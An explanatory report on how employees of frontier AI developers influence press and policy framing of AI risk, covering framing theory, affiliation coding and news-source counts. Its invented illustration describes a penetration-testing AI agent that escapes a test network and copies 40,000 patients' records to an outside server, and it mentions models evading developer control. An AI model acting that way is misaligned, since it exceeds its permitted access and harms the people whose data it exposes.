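# How frontier AI developers' staff shape the framing of AI risk in the press and in policy

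## What it means to frame AI risk, and who the developers' staff are

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in many ways. A bank's software may turn down borrowers because of their race, criminals may use a chatbot to write fraudulent messages, and some researchers fear that future systems could escape human control and kill a great many people, or everyone. Newspapers, scholars and governments argue over which of these dangers to deal with first. The people they listen to include employees of frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These employees, from chief executives to researchers and policy teams, talk to reporters, brief legislators and write papers that officials cite, while working for businesses that new rules could constrain or enrich.

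How far these people shape the debate is an empirical question. Asking it properly takes a few terms from communication research and political science.

### Framing

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in a text (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience) so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which reporters picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four parts, and a writer's omissions can matter as much as the content.

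In an invented example, a hospital hires a firm to look for weaknesses in its computers. The firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to search a test copy of the network. The agent finds a way into the live network and copies the records of 40,000 patients to an outside server. No patient is physically harmed. Three reporters could write quite different stories from these facts.

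| | Extinction framing | Present-harm framing | Framing of national competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AI system acted outside human control | 40,000 people lost their privacy | Hostile states may have agents that can do the same |
| Cause | Developers train systems whose behaviour they cannot predict | The hospital and its contractor skimped on safeguards | The country has been slow to build AI for its own defence |
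| Judgement | Building stronger systems is reckless | The firms were careless and the patients pay for it | Falling behind would be irresponsible |
| Remedy | A halt to training, or a licence for it | Compensation, and enforcement of privacy law | Public money and lighter rules for domestic developers |

An extinction framing presents AI risk chiefly as loss of human control or the death of humanity, while a present-harm framing presents it chiefly as harm already occurring, such as discrimination, fraud or lost work. All three reporters can write accurate stories, but each story puts the costs on different parties. In the present-harm story, the hospital and its contractor pay. In the extinction story, the developer pays, unless the licence is so expensive that only large developers can get one, in which case its smaller rivals pay. So nobody can infer from a company's commercial interest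 which framing its staff will prefer.

Sociologists call the struggle between rival framings a framing contest. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for such contests in some 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts on Twitter, and in 57 interviews with people who work in AI. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, which is where the extinction framing and the framing of national competition collide. (Their interviewees were AI practitioners in general, whom they recruited through LinkedIn, so the study is not evidence about frontier developers' staff in particular.)

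The best-known evidence that framing changes minds is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the psychologists described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it.

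That result can't be applied directly to AI, because the two disease questions contained identical facts, whereas the three hospital stories select different facts about the same event. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) objected to calling the second kind of difference framing. They argued that a story about financial risks and a story about social consequences differ in content, and that a concept covering both would end up covering most of persuasion. On their strict view, someone who starts to worry about AI after reading about extinction may simply have learned of a danger. Entman's broader definition is still better for studying sources, because the aim there is to find out who selects which facts. But using it does not justify assuming an effect as large as the one in the disease experiment, and Entman himself warned that the presence of a frame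 in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

### Agenda-setting

The press also affects which issues people consider important. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, cited the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also sorted the political coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town into 15 categories. The correlation between how much major coverage each issue received and how voters ranked the issues was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

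McCombs and Shaw did not claim that this proved the effect. Voters and editors may both have been responding to the Vietnam War. They thought it unlikely that Chapel Hill's voters had influenced the editors, because most of the outlets were national and none came from Chapel Hill.

Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether we think about an issue, from framing, which affects how we think about it. They suspected that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing probably requires the reader to pay attention. The distinction is useful for studying AI risk, although some scholars treat framing as a refined form of agenda-setting. Coverage of AI risk could double while reporters describe the same dangers, or stay level while they shift from writing about fraud to writing about extinction. A researcher who only counted articles would miss the second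 change.

### Which companies and which people

There is no agreed list of frontier developers. California's legislators defined them by the amount of computing used in training. In AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a law on transparency in frontier AI, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had annual revenues above 500 million dollars. The computing threshold is precise, but outsiders may not know how much computing a company used, and the law requires a state agency to consider that difficulty when it reviews the definitions each year.

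Other bodies simply name companies. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, seven outside reviewers graded nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own safety association, lists six members in its *Membership*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only four companies appear on both lists. To join the Forum, a firm must first publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety risks. A researcher who used its members as the sample would therefore find that developers talk about such risks partly because firms that don't were never eligible to join.

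The people at a company who speak about risk do different jobs. Executives speak for the firm, and reporters treat what they say as news whether or not the executives know the technical details. Researchers build and test the models and sign scientific papers. When they speak, they may be giving the company's position or only their own. Policy staff deal with government officials daily, and reporters usually quote them less often than chief executives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists several policy staff, including Anthropic's Head of Global Affairs and Google DeepMind's Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs.

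Two other groups are harder to classify: former staff, and academics who also hold a post at a developer. Former staff are no longer paid by the company and may have left in protest, but some still own shares in it or have confidentiality obligations to it. When a newspaper gives only an academic's university, it omits an affiliation that readers need to know about. Including or excluding these groups can determine a study's result, so a claim about "AI company employees" means little unless its author says which of them it includes.

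### Why reporters and officials seek them out

A reporter who wants to know how an unreleased model behaved in a test has few people to ask. The Californian legislators noted in their findings that companies research the effects of their own technology internally, and that public trust would benefit from access to the results. Their law provides only part of that access. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but may redact trade secrets from what it publishes. Its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. Even the Future of Life Institute's reviewers relied on public material and an optional questionnaire for companies.

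In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an interview study of corporate influence in the United States, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) regard some industry participation in policy-making as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and information about what companies are doing.

But the people who can describe the systems have employers with a stake in the rules. They might play risk down to help their employers avoid regulation. They might also play it up, because established firms may welcome strict rules, such as licences, that keep newcomers out, an older theory that Wei and colleagues trace to the economist George Stigler. An employee who has seen a model do something alarming might use the same words before a committee as one who wants smaller competitors shut out, so listeners cannot tell a speaker's motive from the words alone. A warning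 may still be true when the speaker has a stake in the outcome.

### Four claims that run together

Complaints that "the AI companies control the debate" usually combine several claims: that the companies' staff take part in the debate, that they say different things from other people, that others adopt their framings, and that policy changes as a result. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

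Presence is measured by counting, which requires a defined set of articles, hearings or papers, a rule for deciding who works for whom, and a total to compare the count with. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviews research on the news and concludes that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI. But "industry" includes any technology company, not only frontier developers, and most of the studies predate the boom in generative AI. Nielsen also found the coverage generally positive, and a company can appear in the news often without its staff saying anything about risk.

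To show that developers' staff say different things about AI risk than other people do, a researcher has to compare the two groups in the same setting and on the same question. If a company's written submission on a bill differs from a professor's remark to a reporter, the setting alone could explain the difference. News quotations are also harder to compare because reporters choose which ones to use. Even a real difference would not show whether the staff influenced anyone.

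To count as uptake, a framing has to appear among the staff before it appears elsewhere, and there has to be a link between the two, such as a citation, a borrowed phrase or a meeting. Research on agenda-setting, as AURA Lab's *agenda setting theory* describes it, tests the time lag between coverage and public concern as well as the correlation. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Scheufele and Tewksbury cite work in which the public's framing of an issue substantially influenced the news, and Anthis and colleagues treat frames as circulating between AI professionals and public discourse. Developers' staff may have picked up a framing from academics or newspapers, in which case its later spread is poor evidence of their influence.

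To attribute a policy change to developers' staff, a researcher must say what the government would have done without them. The Californian law shows how easy it is to assume the answer without evidence. The law notes that the major developers had already made voluntary safety frameworks an industry best practice, and it requires large developers to publish such frameworks. It defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from one incident, and includes cases in which a model evades its developer's control. The hospital breach would fall well below that threshold. A reader might conclude from these provisions that developers' staff had written their own view of AI risk into law.

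The companies may have influenced the bill, but an analysis by the California State Assembly traces it to the report of a working group that the governor convened after he vetoed a broader bill. The resemblance between company practice and the statute is a reason to look for influence, but showing it would take more evidence, such as drafts from before and after a meeting with the companies. Events can also influence legislators without the companies' involvement, as the AI security incidents of July to October 2026 may have done.

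The claims also don't have to hold in order. A policy officer could get a clause removed in a private meeting even if no newspaper took up any framing. Staff could also influence officials by saying the same things as independent scientists, if officials trust those statements more when they come from people who build the systems. A study therefore can't rule out an effect on policy by finding no uptake in the press, or establish one by counting many quotations.

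### Regulatory capture and information capture

Regulatory capture is the most serious charge in this field and the one people make most loosely. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policy-makers. This excludes bad laws that companies did not influence, as well as good laws that companies persuaded officials to pass. The definition covers rules that are too weak as well as the entry barriers that Stigler had in mind. Companies may influence policy-makers directly or through academics, think tanks or the press, but indirect influence counts only if those intermediaries in turn affected policy.

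Whether a law was captured depends partly on what counts as the public interest, which is hard to settle. People who prioritize innovation and people who prioritize preventing harm can agree on every fact about how the law came about and still disagree on whether it was captured. Anyone who claims capture should therefore state the standard they are using to judge the outcome, as well as give evidence of influence.

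Information capture, in its narrow sense, means gaining control over a regulator's decision through the volume or complexity of the information supplied. A small office that receives thousands of pages of test results, written in terms only the sender's engineers understand, may adopt the sender's summary because it cannot check the rest, even if every page is accurate. Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any way companies shape what policy-makers know. The mechanisms they include are information overload, agenda-setting and information management. The narrow sense is easier to test because a researcher can check how much material arrived, who in the office could assess it, and whether the decision followed the sender's account when an independent one was available.

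## Deciding who counts as a developer's employee

To count how often developers' staff speak about AI risk, researchers must first decide who counts as staff. They do this by affiliation coding, which means writing down a rule and using it to assign each speaker or author to a category of employer. In one much-criticised article on AI policy, the share of authors who worked for a frontier developer or had company ties is zero, 6 per cent or 29 per cent, depending on which of several reasonable rules they apply.

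### Companies and dates

A coder first needs a list of companies that count as developers. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) used the affiliations printed on 58,687 language technology papers to classify their authors. They counted as industry every organisation they could reasonably assume was a for-profit company, based on abbreviations such as "Ltd" and brand names such as Meta, OpenAI and Uber. They found that 27.65 per cent of the papers had at least one industry author, rising to more than one in three in 2024. These figures don't give the frontier developers' share, because they also include staff at companies such as Uber. They also count papers rather than people, so a paper with one company author among ten is included. Only 2.68 per cent of the papers came entirely from companies.

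The coder also has to decide when a tie must exist. The natural choice is the day the person spoke, but researchers usually look people up later. Suppose a professor criticised Google in 2019 and took a job there in 2022. A coder who checked her web page in 2023 would record the criticism as coming from a Google employee.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Nature* expects authors to disclose competing interests from the previous three years, *PNAS* from the previous four and *Science* from the previous five. A look-back period like this makes sense for an academic whose company grant ended recently, but it works badly for staff who left after a quarrel. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) says that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused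 to retract work on problems with large language models. She was fired in late 2020, so a five-year rule would have coded her as tied to Google until late 2025. Former staff therefore need their own category, with the leaving date beside each name.

### Ties short of a full-time job

An academic who also holds a paid post at a developer should count as that developer's employee, even if the university pays most of the salary, because the developer can still restrict what they say. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and decide whether their work can be published, and a part-time contract can contain the same terms. The coder should record both employers.

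Board members, shareholders and researchers with company grants are not developers' staff in the strict sense. Board members do have duties to the company. A shareholder may lose more from a new rule than any employee, but holdings in private companies are seldom public. Researchers with grants are further removed, because the company can decline to renew their money but can't normally tell them what to say to a reporter. A study that doesn't count these people as staff should still record what is known about their ties to the company, because they are a poor substitute for people with no such ties.

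Some ties to industry are so weak that any rule for classifying them looks arbitrary. The 2026 study of industry influence on social media research has four authors, two of whom belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. They disclosed this, along with conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, a paid talk at Amazon and one author's role on a Meta grant from which he received no money. A rule that counted funding of a person's institution would count the two authors at the centre as part of the industry.

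### Ties that authors leave out

The study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues gives the best measure of how much a coder misses by reading only what authors disclose. The researchers looked for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in 295 papers from leading journals. Eight per cent of the papers had a company employee among the authors, and 20 per cent showed some tie to industry in the text, including the funding notes. When the researchers also searched publication records and public lists of company awards, they found ties within the journals' disclosure periods for 49 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie. The study is about social media, so its percentages don't carry over to AI, but two of the companies it covers, Meta and Google, are also frontier AI developers.

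The most common tie was past collaboration with a company's employees, which is weaker than a grant or a salary, so the 49 per cent is not the share of papers that companies paid for. But the search also missed many ties. The researchers could also check the CVs of the academics who edited the papers, and found that public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Public records also omit consulting, shares, board seats and unrestricted gifts.

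The extra search can also skew comparisons. The study found ties for 34 per cent of editors and 21 per cent of authors, but the researchers read CVs only for the editors, so some of the gap may come from looking harder. A study of AI risk would have the same problem if it investigated outspoken professors but accepted what everyone else's web page said. A coder should search the same records for every name and, where nothing turns up, write "no tie found" rather than "independent", because the search can't show that no tie exists. A separate column should record whether the author disclosed the tie.

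### One article, counted several ways

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that if legislators want to commit to far-reaching rules, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. It appeared in September 2024, during the debate over the Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, and listed each of its 17 authors under a university or research institute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objected that five of them had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau, listed under McGill University, was Meta's vice-president for AI research. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies, among them World Labs, Together AI and Databricks.

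A coder who relied on the printed affiliations would find no company authors among the 17. Counting employees of a frontier developer gives one, or 6 per cent, because the co-founders' companies are not in the Future of Life Institute's index or the Frontier Model Forum. Counting anyone with a for-profit tie gives five, or 29 per cent.

Pineau has since left Meta. Hemmadi (2025) gave her last day as 30 May 2025 in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*, and in August Hemmadi (2025) reported that she was joining the Canadian company Cohere as chief AI officer. If the coder goes by the date of the article, her departure doesn't affect the count. If the coder goes by current jobs, Casper and colleagues' list no longer includes any developer employees, because Cohere is on neither of those two lists of developers. The industry count for the same article also falls to 4 in 17 after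 May and returns to 5 in August.

Joëlle Pineau was a McGill professor throughout. Meta hired her from there in 2017, and the University of Ottawa's 2026 profile, *Joëlle Pineau*, still lists the McGill post alongside the one at Cohere. The label on the article was therefore accurate, but it left out the employer with the most at stake in AI legislation.

The article's authors responded to the disclosure problem in stages. In October 2024, before Casper and colleagues published their criticism, they added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal. The note named no companies, and Casper and colleagues did not accept it as disclosure. A later version, with 20 authors, came out in the journal *Science* on 31 July 2025. Its text cites Casper and colleagues on the past misuse of evidence-based policy without taking up their complaint about disclosure,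 but its acknowledgements do name companies. Eight authors have a for-profit tie there, including Li, Liang and Stoica. Sanjeev Arora, who was not among Casper and colleagues' five, disclosed part-time employment at Meta. The acknowledgements mention neither Varoquaux's company nor Pineau's years at Meta, which had ended two months earlier and fell well within the journal's five-year period. (Either author may have told the editors privately.)

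| Rule | September 2024 version, 17 authors | July 2025 version, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Company printed beside the author's name | 0 | 0 |
| Known employee of a frontier developer on the day of publication | 1 (6%) | 1 (5%) |
| The same, plus anyone known to have left a frontier developer in the previous five years | 1 (6%) | 2 (10%) |
| Any known for-profit tie in the previous five years | 5 (29%) | 10 (50%) |

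The developer count in the second row stays at one only because Arora takes Pineau's place. Arora also signed the 2024 version, and if he already worked for Meta then, that version had two developer employees, or 12 per cent. The rise in the bottom row is just as uncertain. Four of the five people who account for it also signed in 2024, and the acknowledgements don't date their ties, so better disclosure may explain most of the increase.

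These figures don't establish that any company shaped the article, either. Casper and colleagues worried that a demand for more evidence suits firms that face regulation. But the article's 2024 version also suggested that transparency requirements for advanced models would help, and those would apply to Meta as well as its competitors.

### Two older counts of academics

Studies from before the generative AI boom had already run into these difficulties. The best known is *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford. The researchers used Google Scholar profiles to find the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each of them since 1980. They had to drop one of the British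 names for lack of reliable data.

Ten people received 76.9 per cent of the mentions in Britain, and another ten received 70 per cent in the United States. In each country, more than half of the scholars received no mentions. Being cited often by other researchers did not help, as the ten most cited academics got 7.5 per cent of the British mentions and 3.6 per cent of the American ones, while people who worked for companies got far more attention.

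| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars with a company job | 20 of 149 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |

Brennen and colleagues estimated that, in Britain, scholars with a company job received 34.6 times as many mentions as those without one, after adjusting for citations, length of career, gender and field. In the United States, they received 20.6 times as many. Brennen and colleagues warned that these estimates were very uncertain. Simple averages from the same data give ratios of about 8 for Britain and 11 for the United States.

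The study counted people as industry scholars only if they were clearly in paid employment at a for-profit company. It ignored ties to small start-ups, so a professor who had founded one would have been coded as unaffiliated. It also applied each person's 2019 status to every mention back to 1980. If a company hired someone in 2015, press mentions of that person in the 1990s counted as attention to an industry scholar. The study defined academics loosely, by whether they had a university email address, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had one on his profile.

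Misclassifying even one person can affect the results substantially because a few people received most of the attention. The ten most mentioned scholars accounted for an average of seven or eight per cent each of a country's total mentions, so moving one of them between categories could shift the industry share by that much.

The researchers did not claim to know why company scholars were in the news so often. Company press offices may have promoted them. Companies had also been hiring prominent academics, so some of the scholars may have been well known before they joined. The study counted names without analysing what the scholars said, so it doesn't show whether they talked about risk at all, or talked about it differently from their colleagues.

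The other early count concerns money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the big technology companies' relations with universities to the tobacco industry's. As Casper and colleagues summarise it, a large majority of computer-science academics had at some point worked for one of these companies or received funding or an award from one. This rule is very broad. It has no time limit, and it counts a student prize from fifteen years ago the same as a current salary. The finding is good evidence that contact between the companies and computer-science departments was normal by 2021, but much weaker evidence of how many academics depended on the companies at any given moment.

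### A narrow rule or a broad one

The case for a narrow rule is that it measures what most people mean by "AI company employees". Employers can instruct, silence or dismiss their staff, and a second coder can usually check whether someone worked for a developer. A broad rule groups together people under very different pressures. It can also leave too few people in the comparison group. In the social media study, authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a disclosable tie. If AI research had followed the same pattern, a researcher who excluded everyone with a tie would be comparing developers' staff with less prominent academics, and might mistake a difference in seniority for a difference in employer.

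The argument for a broad rule is that companies can influence a field without giving orders, by funding scientists whom a count of employees would leave out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe what philosophers of science call industrial selection, in which a company funds the scientists in a varied group whose views already suit it and then leaves them alone. The scientists remain honest and say what they would have said anyway, but they have more money, publish more and rise faster than colleagues whose work suits the company less.

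A rule for who counts as an employee tends to hide a real difference between developers' staff and other people if it is too narrow or too broad. If grants affect what academics say, a narrow rule makes the two groups look more alike by counting company-funded academics as outsiders. A broad rule does the same if grants have no effect, because it adds people who speak as outsiders do to the company group. Researchers who find no difference under one rule should therefore repeat the study under the other.

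It is easy to give both a narrow and a broad count if the coder has recorded the type of tie, its dates and the evidence for it, rather than just yes or no. People can then be sorted into four groups: current employees of frontier developers, former employees, people with other company ties, and people with no known tie. The narrow count is relevant to the complaint that the developers' own people dominate a debate, and the broad count to the complaint that hardly anyone in it is free of company money. For the 2024 article, someone making the first complaint can fairly cite 6 per cent, but not 29 per cent.

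## Counting who is quoted in the news

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from the first three months of 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues) covered ten German newspapers and magazines over a longer period that included those months. In that study, people from companies of any kind made up only 30 per cent of the speakers, and scientists made up another 30 per cent. The two studies can therefore be cited for opposite conclusions about whether industry dominates AI news. Neither singled out frontier developers or articles about risk, so neither figure directly measures who talks about AI risk in the press.

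### The steps of a count

Researchers begin by choosing outlets and dates. Lüders and colleagues chose national outlets such as *Bild* and *Der Spiegel* and regional ones such as the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*. They covered the 17 months from 1 November 2022 to 1 April 2024, starting in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The German team collected articles by searching a press database for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" (the kind of AI that produces text). In a test, the search found every relevant article, but its F-score, a combined measure of completeness and accuracy, was only 0.78, so more than a third of the hits were irrelevant. The team removed irrelevant articles by hand and kept 905, or 0.11 per cent of everything the ten titles published in that time. They also left out articles on AI in general that did not mention language models, so a report on a biased facial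 recognition system would not be in the sample, even if it covered risk in detail.

Software then picked out 10,422 names in the articles. A coder removed companies, chatbots and people whom reporters had mentioned without quoting or paraphrasing, and recorded where each remaining person worked. This left 1,247 speakers on language models in 689 articles, about two per article.

Finally, a second person codes some of the material again, because a result that depends on one coder's judgement is worth little. Researchers often report the level of agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

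alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.8 is the usual standard for firm conclusions. Suppose two coders answer a yes-or-no question about each speaker and disagree on 10 per cent of speakers. If half the answers are "yes", chance would produce disagreement on 50 per cent, and alpha is 0.8. If nine in ten are "yes", chance would produce disagreement on only 18 per cent, and alpha drops to 0.44 even though the coders disagree just as often.

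One coder did all the main coding for the German study, and agreement with a second coder (alpha) ranged from 0.64 to 1. Agreement was lowest on whether a speaker had said anything about language models. Lüders and colleagues note that the answers to that question were lopsided, which may have lowered alpha.

### Quotations, people or articles

The unit a researcher counts affects the result more than any other choice. An article about a new AI model might contain ten quotations: six from the developer's chief executive, two from a professor, one from a campaigner and one from a government official. Industry would then have 60 per cent of the quotations but only 25 per cent of the people quoted. If the researcher counted articles with at least one industry source, the figure would be 100 per cent.

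The gap widens when the same person is quoted repeatedly, for example if a newspaper publishes thirty such articles, all quoting the same chief executive but each quoting a different professor, campaigner and official.

| What the researcher counts | Industry share, one article | Industry share, thirty articles |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 6 of 10 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| People, once per article | 1 of 4 (25%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
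| Different people in the whole sample | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 91 (1%) |
| Articles with an industry source | 1 of 1 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

All of these figures are correct. Among them, the share of quotations best measures how much of the talking the company did, although a word count would be better. Counting people once per article measures whom reporters choose to call. The number of different people quoted helps show how widely reporters look for sources, but it measures dominance poorly, because a chief executive quoted every week counts the same as a professor quoted once.

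The German study counted each person once per article. Elon Musk accounts for 33 of the 1,247 appearances and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for 32, while 83 per cent of the people quoted appeared in just one article. Company people and scientists each made up 30 per cent of appearances, a tie that owes a good deal to Musk and Altman. If the coder classed both men as company people, counting each of them only once would lower the company share to 26 per cent and raise the scientists' share to 31 per cent. A full recount would also merge the repeat appearances of everyone else, including scientists, so these are not the shares that counting every person once would give.

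### What the counts found

The finding that industry leads the coverage goes back to 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Of the unique sources, 33 per cent came from industry and about 17 per cent from universities. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives.

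That second figure, often the one people remember, describes what the articles were about rather than who was quoted in them. The products had little to do with today's frontier developers. They ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The study is now useful mainly as a baseline.

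Barakat's work on the *New York Times* is much closer to this report's subject. In the summary of the full report, *Selective Perspectives* lists Musk and Altman as individuals the newspaper covered frequently, and OpenAI and Google as the organisations it mentioned most. Only 6 per cent of the people quoted came from civil society groups, such as campaign groups and charities. Barakat also looked at how reporters introduced people. They called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" in one article, but elsewhere described company employees simply as AI experts.

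| Study | Material | Unit | Industry | Universities and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | about 17% |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | at most 27% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022 to April 2024 | People quoted on language models, once per article | 30% | 30% |

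The studies' different categories don't explain the gap between 67 and 30 per cent, and ought to make it smaller. Barakat counted people from commercial technology companies, while Lüders and colleagues counted people from any for-profit organisation, including, for example, a law firm or a bakery that uses ChatGPT. With Barakat's narrower category, the German share would have been lower than 30 per cent.

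The results more likely differ because of the newspapers and articles sampled. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are domestic companies for the *New York Times*, which covers their lawsuits and rivalries as business news. One article that Barakat discusses is about a judge dismissing a case that X, Musk's social media company, had brought against an anti-hate group. Her figures come from a single newspaper over three months, so a few running stories could have affected them. The German sample included regional papers and much more about ordinary use of the technology. Education and culture each supplied 6 per cent of its speakers, including the novelist John Grisham, who appeared three times. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, German reporters most often quoted people who used the technology or felt its effects. Measuring how much each of these differences matters would require coding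 both sets of articles with the same rules.

The British and German results are closer than their headlines suggest. Industry had 33 per cent of the sources in the British count and 30 per cent in the German one. The main difference is that scientists had a far bigger share in Germany, which might reflect a change over time or a difference between countries. The topic may also matter, since the German count includes scientists from every discipline, and reporters covering a language model that writes school essays have a reason to call a linguist or an education researcher.

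Lüders and colleagues also examined what kind of expertise the speakers had, which makes their result look less balanced. Among roughly 730 speakers they classed as experts, 41 per cent were experts in building AI, 25 per cent in its ethics and consequences, and only 20 per cent in how the technology works. Almost everyone in the last group was a scientist, while about four-fifths of the experts in building AI worked for AI or software companies. The researchers concluded that German readers got too little independent assessment of what language models can do.

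That conclusion is plausible, but it partly follows from the coding rule. The coder normally put people from AI companies in the builder group because of their employer, whatever they had said. Lüders and colleagues illustrate the rule with a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI is more profound than electricity or fire. Making that remark requires no skill in building anything. Agreement between the two coders on expert status was also below 0.8, and the researchers call their conclusions based on it tentative.

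### Figures that changed in the retelling

Several of these numbers have changed meaning as people repeated them. Brennen and Nielsen's 33 per cent was a share of sources, but the Reuters Institute described it in a press release as a share of articles "based on industry sources". In the invented example above, the share of sources would be 25 per cent and the share of articles 100 per cent.

The meaning of Barakat's figures has shifted in a similar way. She reports the share of people quoted, but *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies influence the rules that govern them, says that the *New York Times* quoted company representatives 67 per cent of the time and that civil society supplied 6 per cent of the quotes. Company executives' share of the quotations would be above 67 per cent if they each got more quotations than other people,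 as in the invented article, and below it if critics got long interviews. Barakat's own article in *Tech Policy Press* conflates two figures for civil society and gives only 3.5 per cent, which is civil society's share of the people mentioned rather than the people quoted.

In the same passage, Birhane and colleagues also write that, in an analysis of 1,000 media articles, journalists quoted corporate actors far more than anyone else, and the 25 most quoted people or organisations included nobody from civil society. They cite *Reframing AI in Civil Society*, a 2023 report by Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden for Rootcause, an organisation that Tanner founded. The media studio The Maybe, where Barakat works, later invited Tanner to present the results. Its announcement, *Insight Session*, describes the material as 30,000 YouTube videos and "thousands" of print articles, so the 1,000 articles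 may be a subset. Although the claim appears in a 2026 paper, it is evidence about coverage in 2023 or earlier.

A list of the 25 most quoted names also can't show each group's share of all quotations. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 quotations, and the name in 25th place has eight of them. Forty campaign groups with five quotations each would together have 200, or 20 per cent, but none would make the list. Industry has a few very famous spokespeople, whereas civil society consists of many small organisations, so a ranking will nearly always make civil society look weaker than its share of quotations would. The finding does show that no campaigner was nearly as prominent as Musk or Altman.

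In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) examined 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They write that the sources were mostly executives, people in power and experts enthusiastic about AI, but they present this as an impression and did not count the sources. The sample was also limited to articles about companies, where executives are the obvious people to quote.

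Vestergaard and colleagues did count articles by topic and tone. Judging by headlines and subheadings, they rated 47 per cent of the articles positive, 32 per cent neutral and 21 per cent negative. In the trade press, 54 per cent were positive and 11 per cent negative, compared with 38 and 34 per cent in national news media. Regulation was the main topic of 18 per cent of the articles in national media and 6 per cent in the trade press. Researchers who sample trade magazines will therefore describe a different debate from those who sample national dailies, even if they study the same country and year.

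### From industry to frontier developers

None of these researchers separated frontier developers from the rest of industry, but the share that developers could have had in the German newspapers can be roughly estimated.

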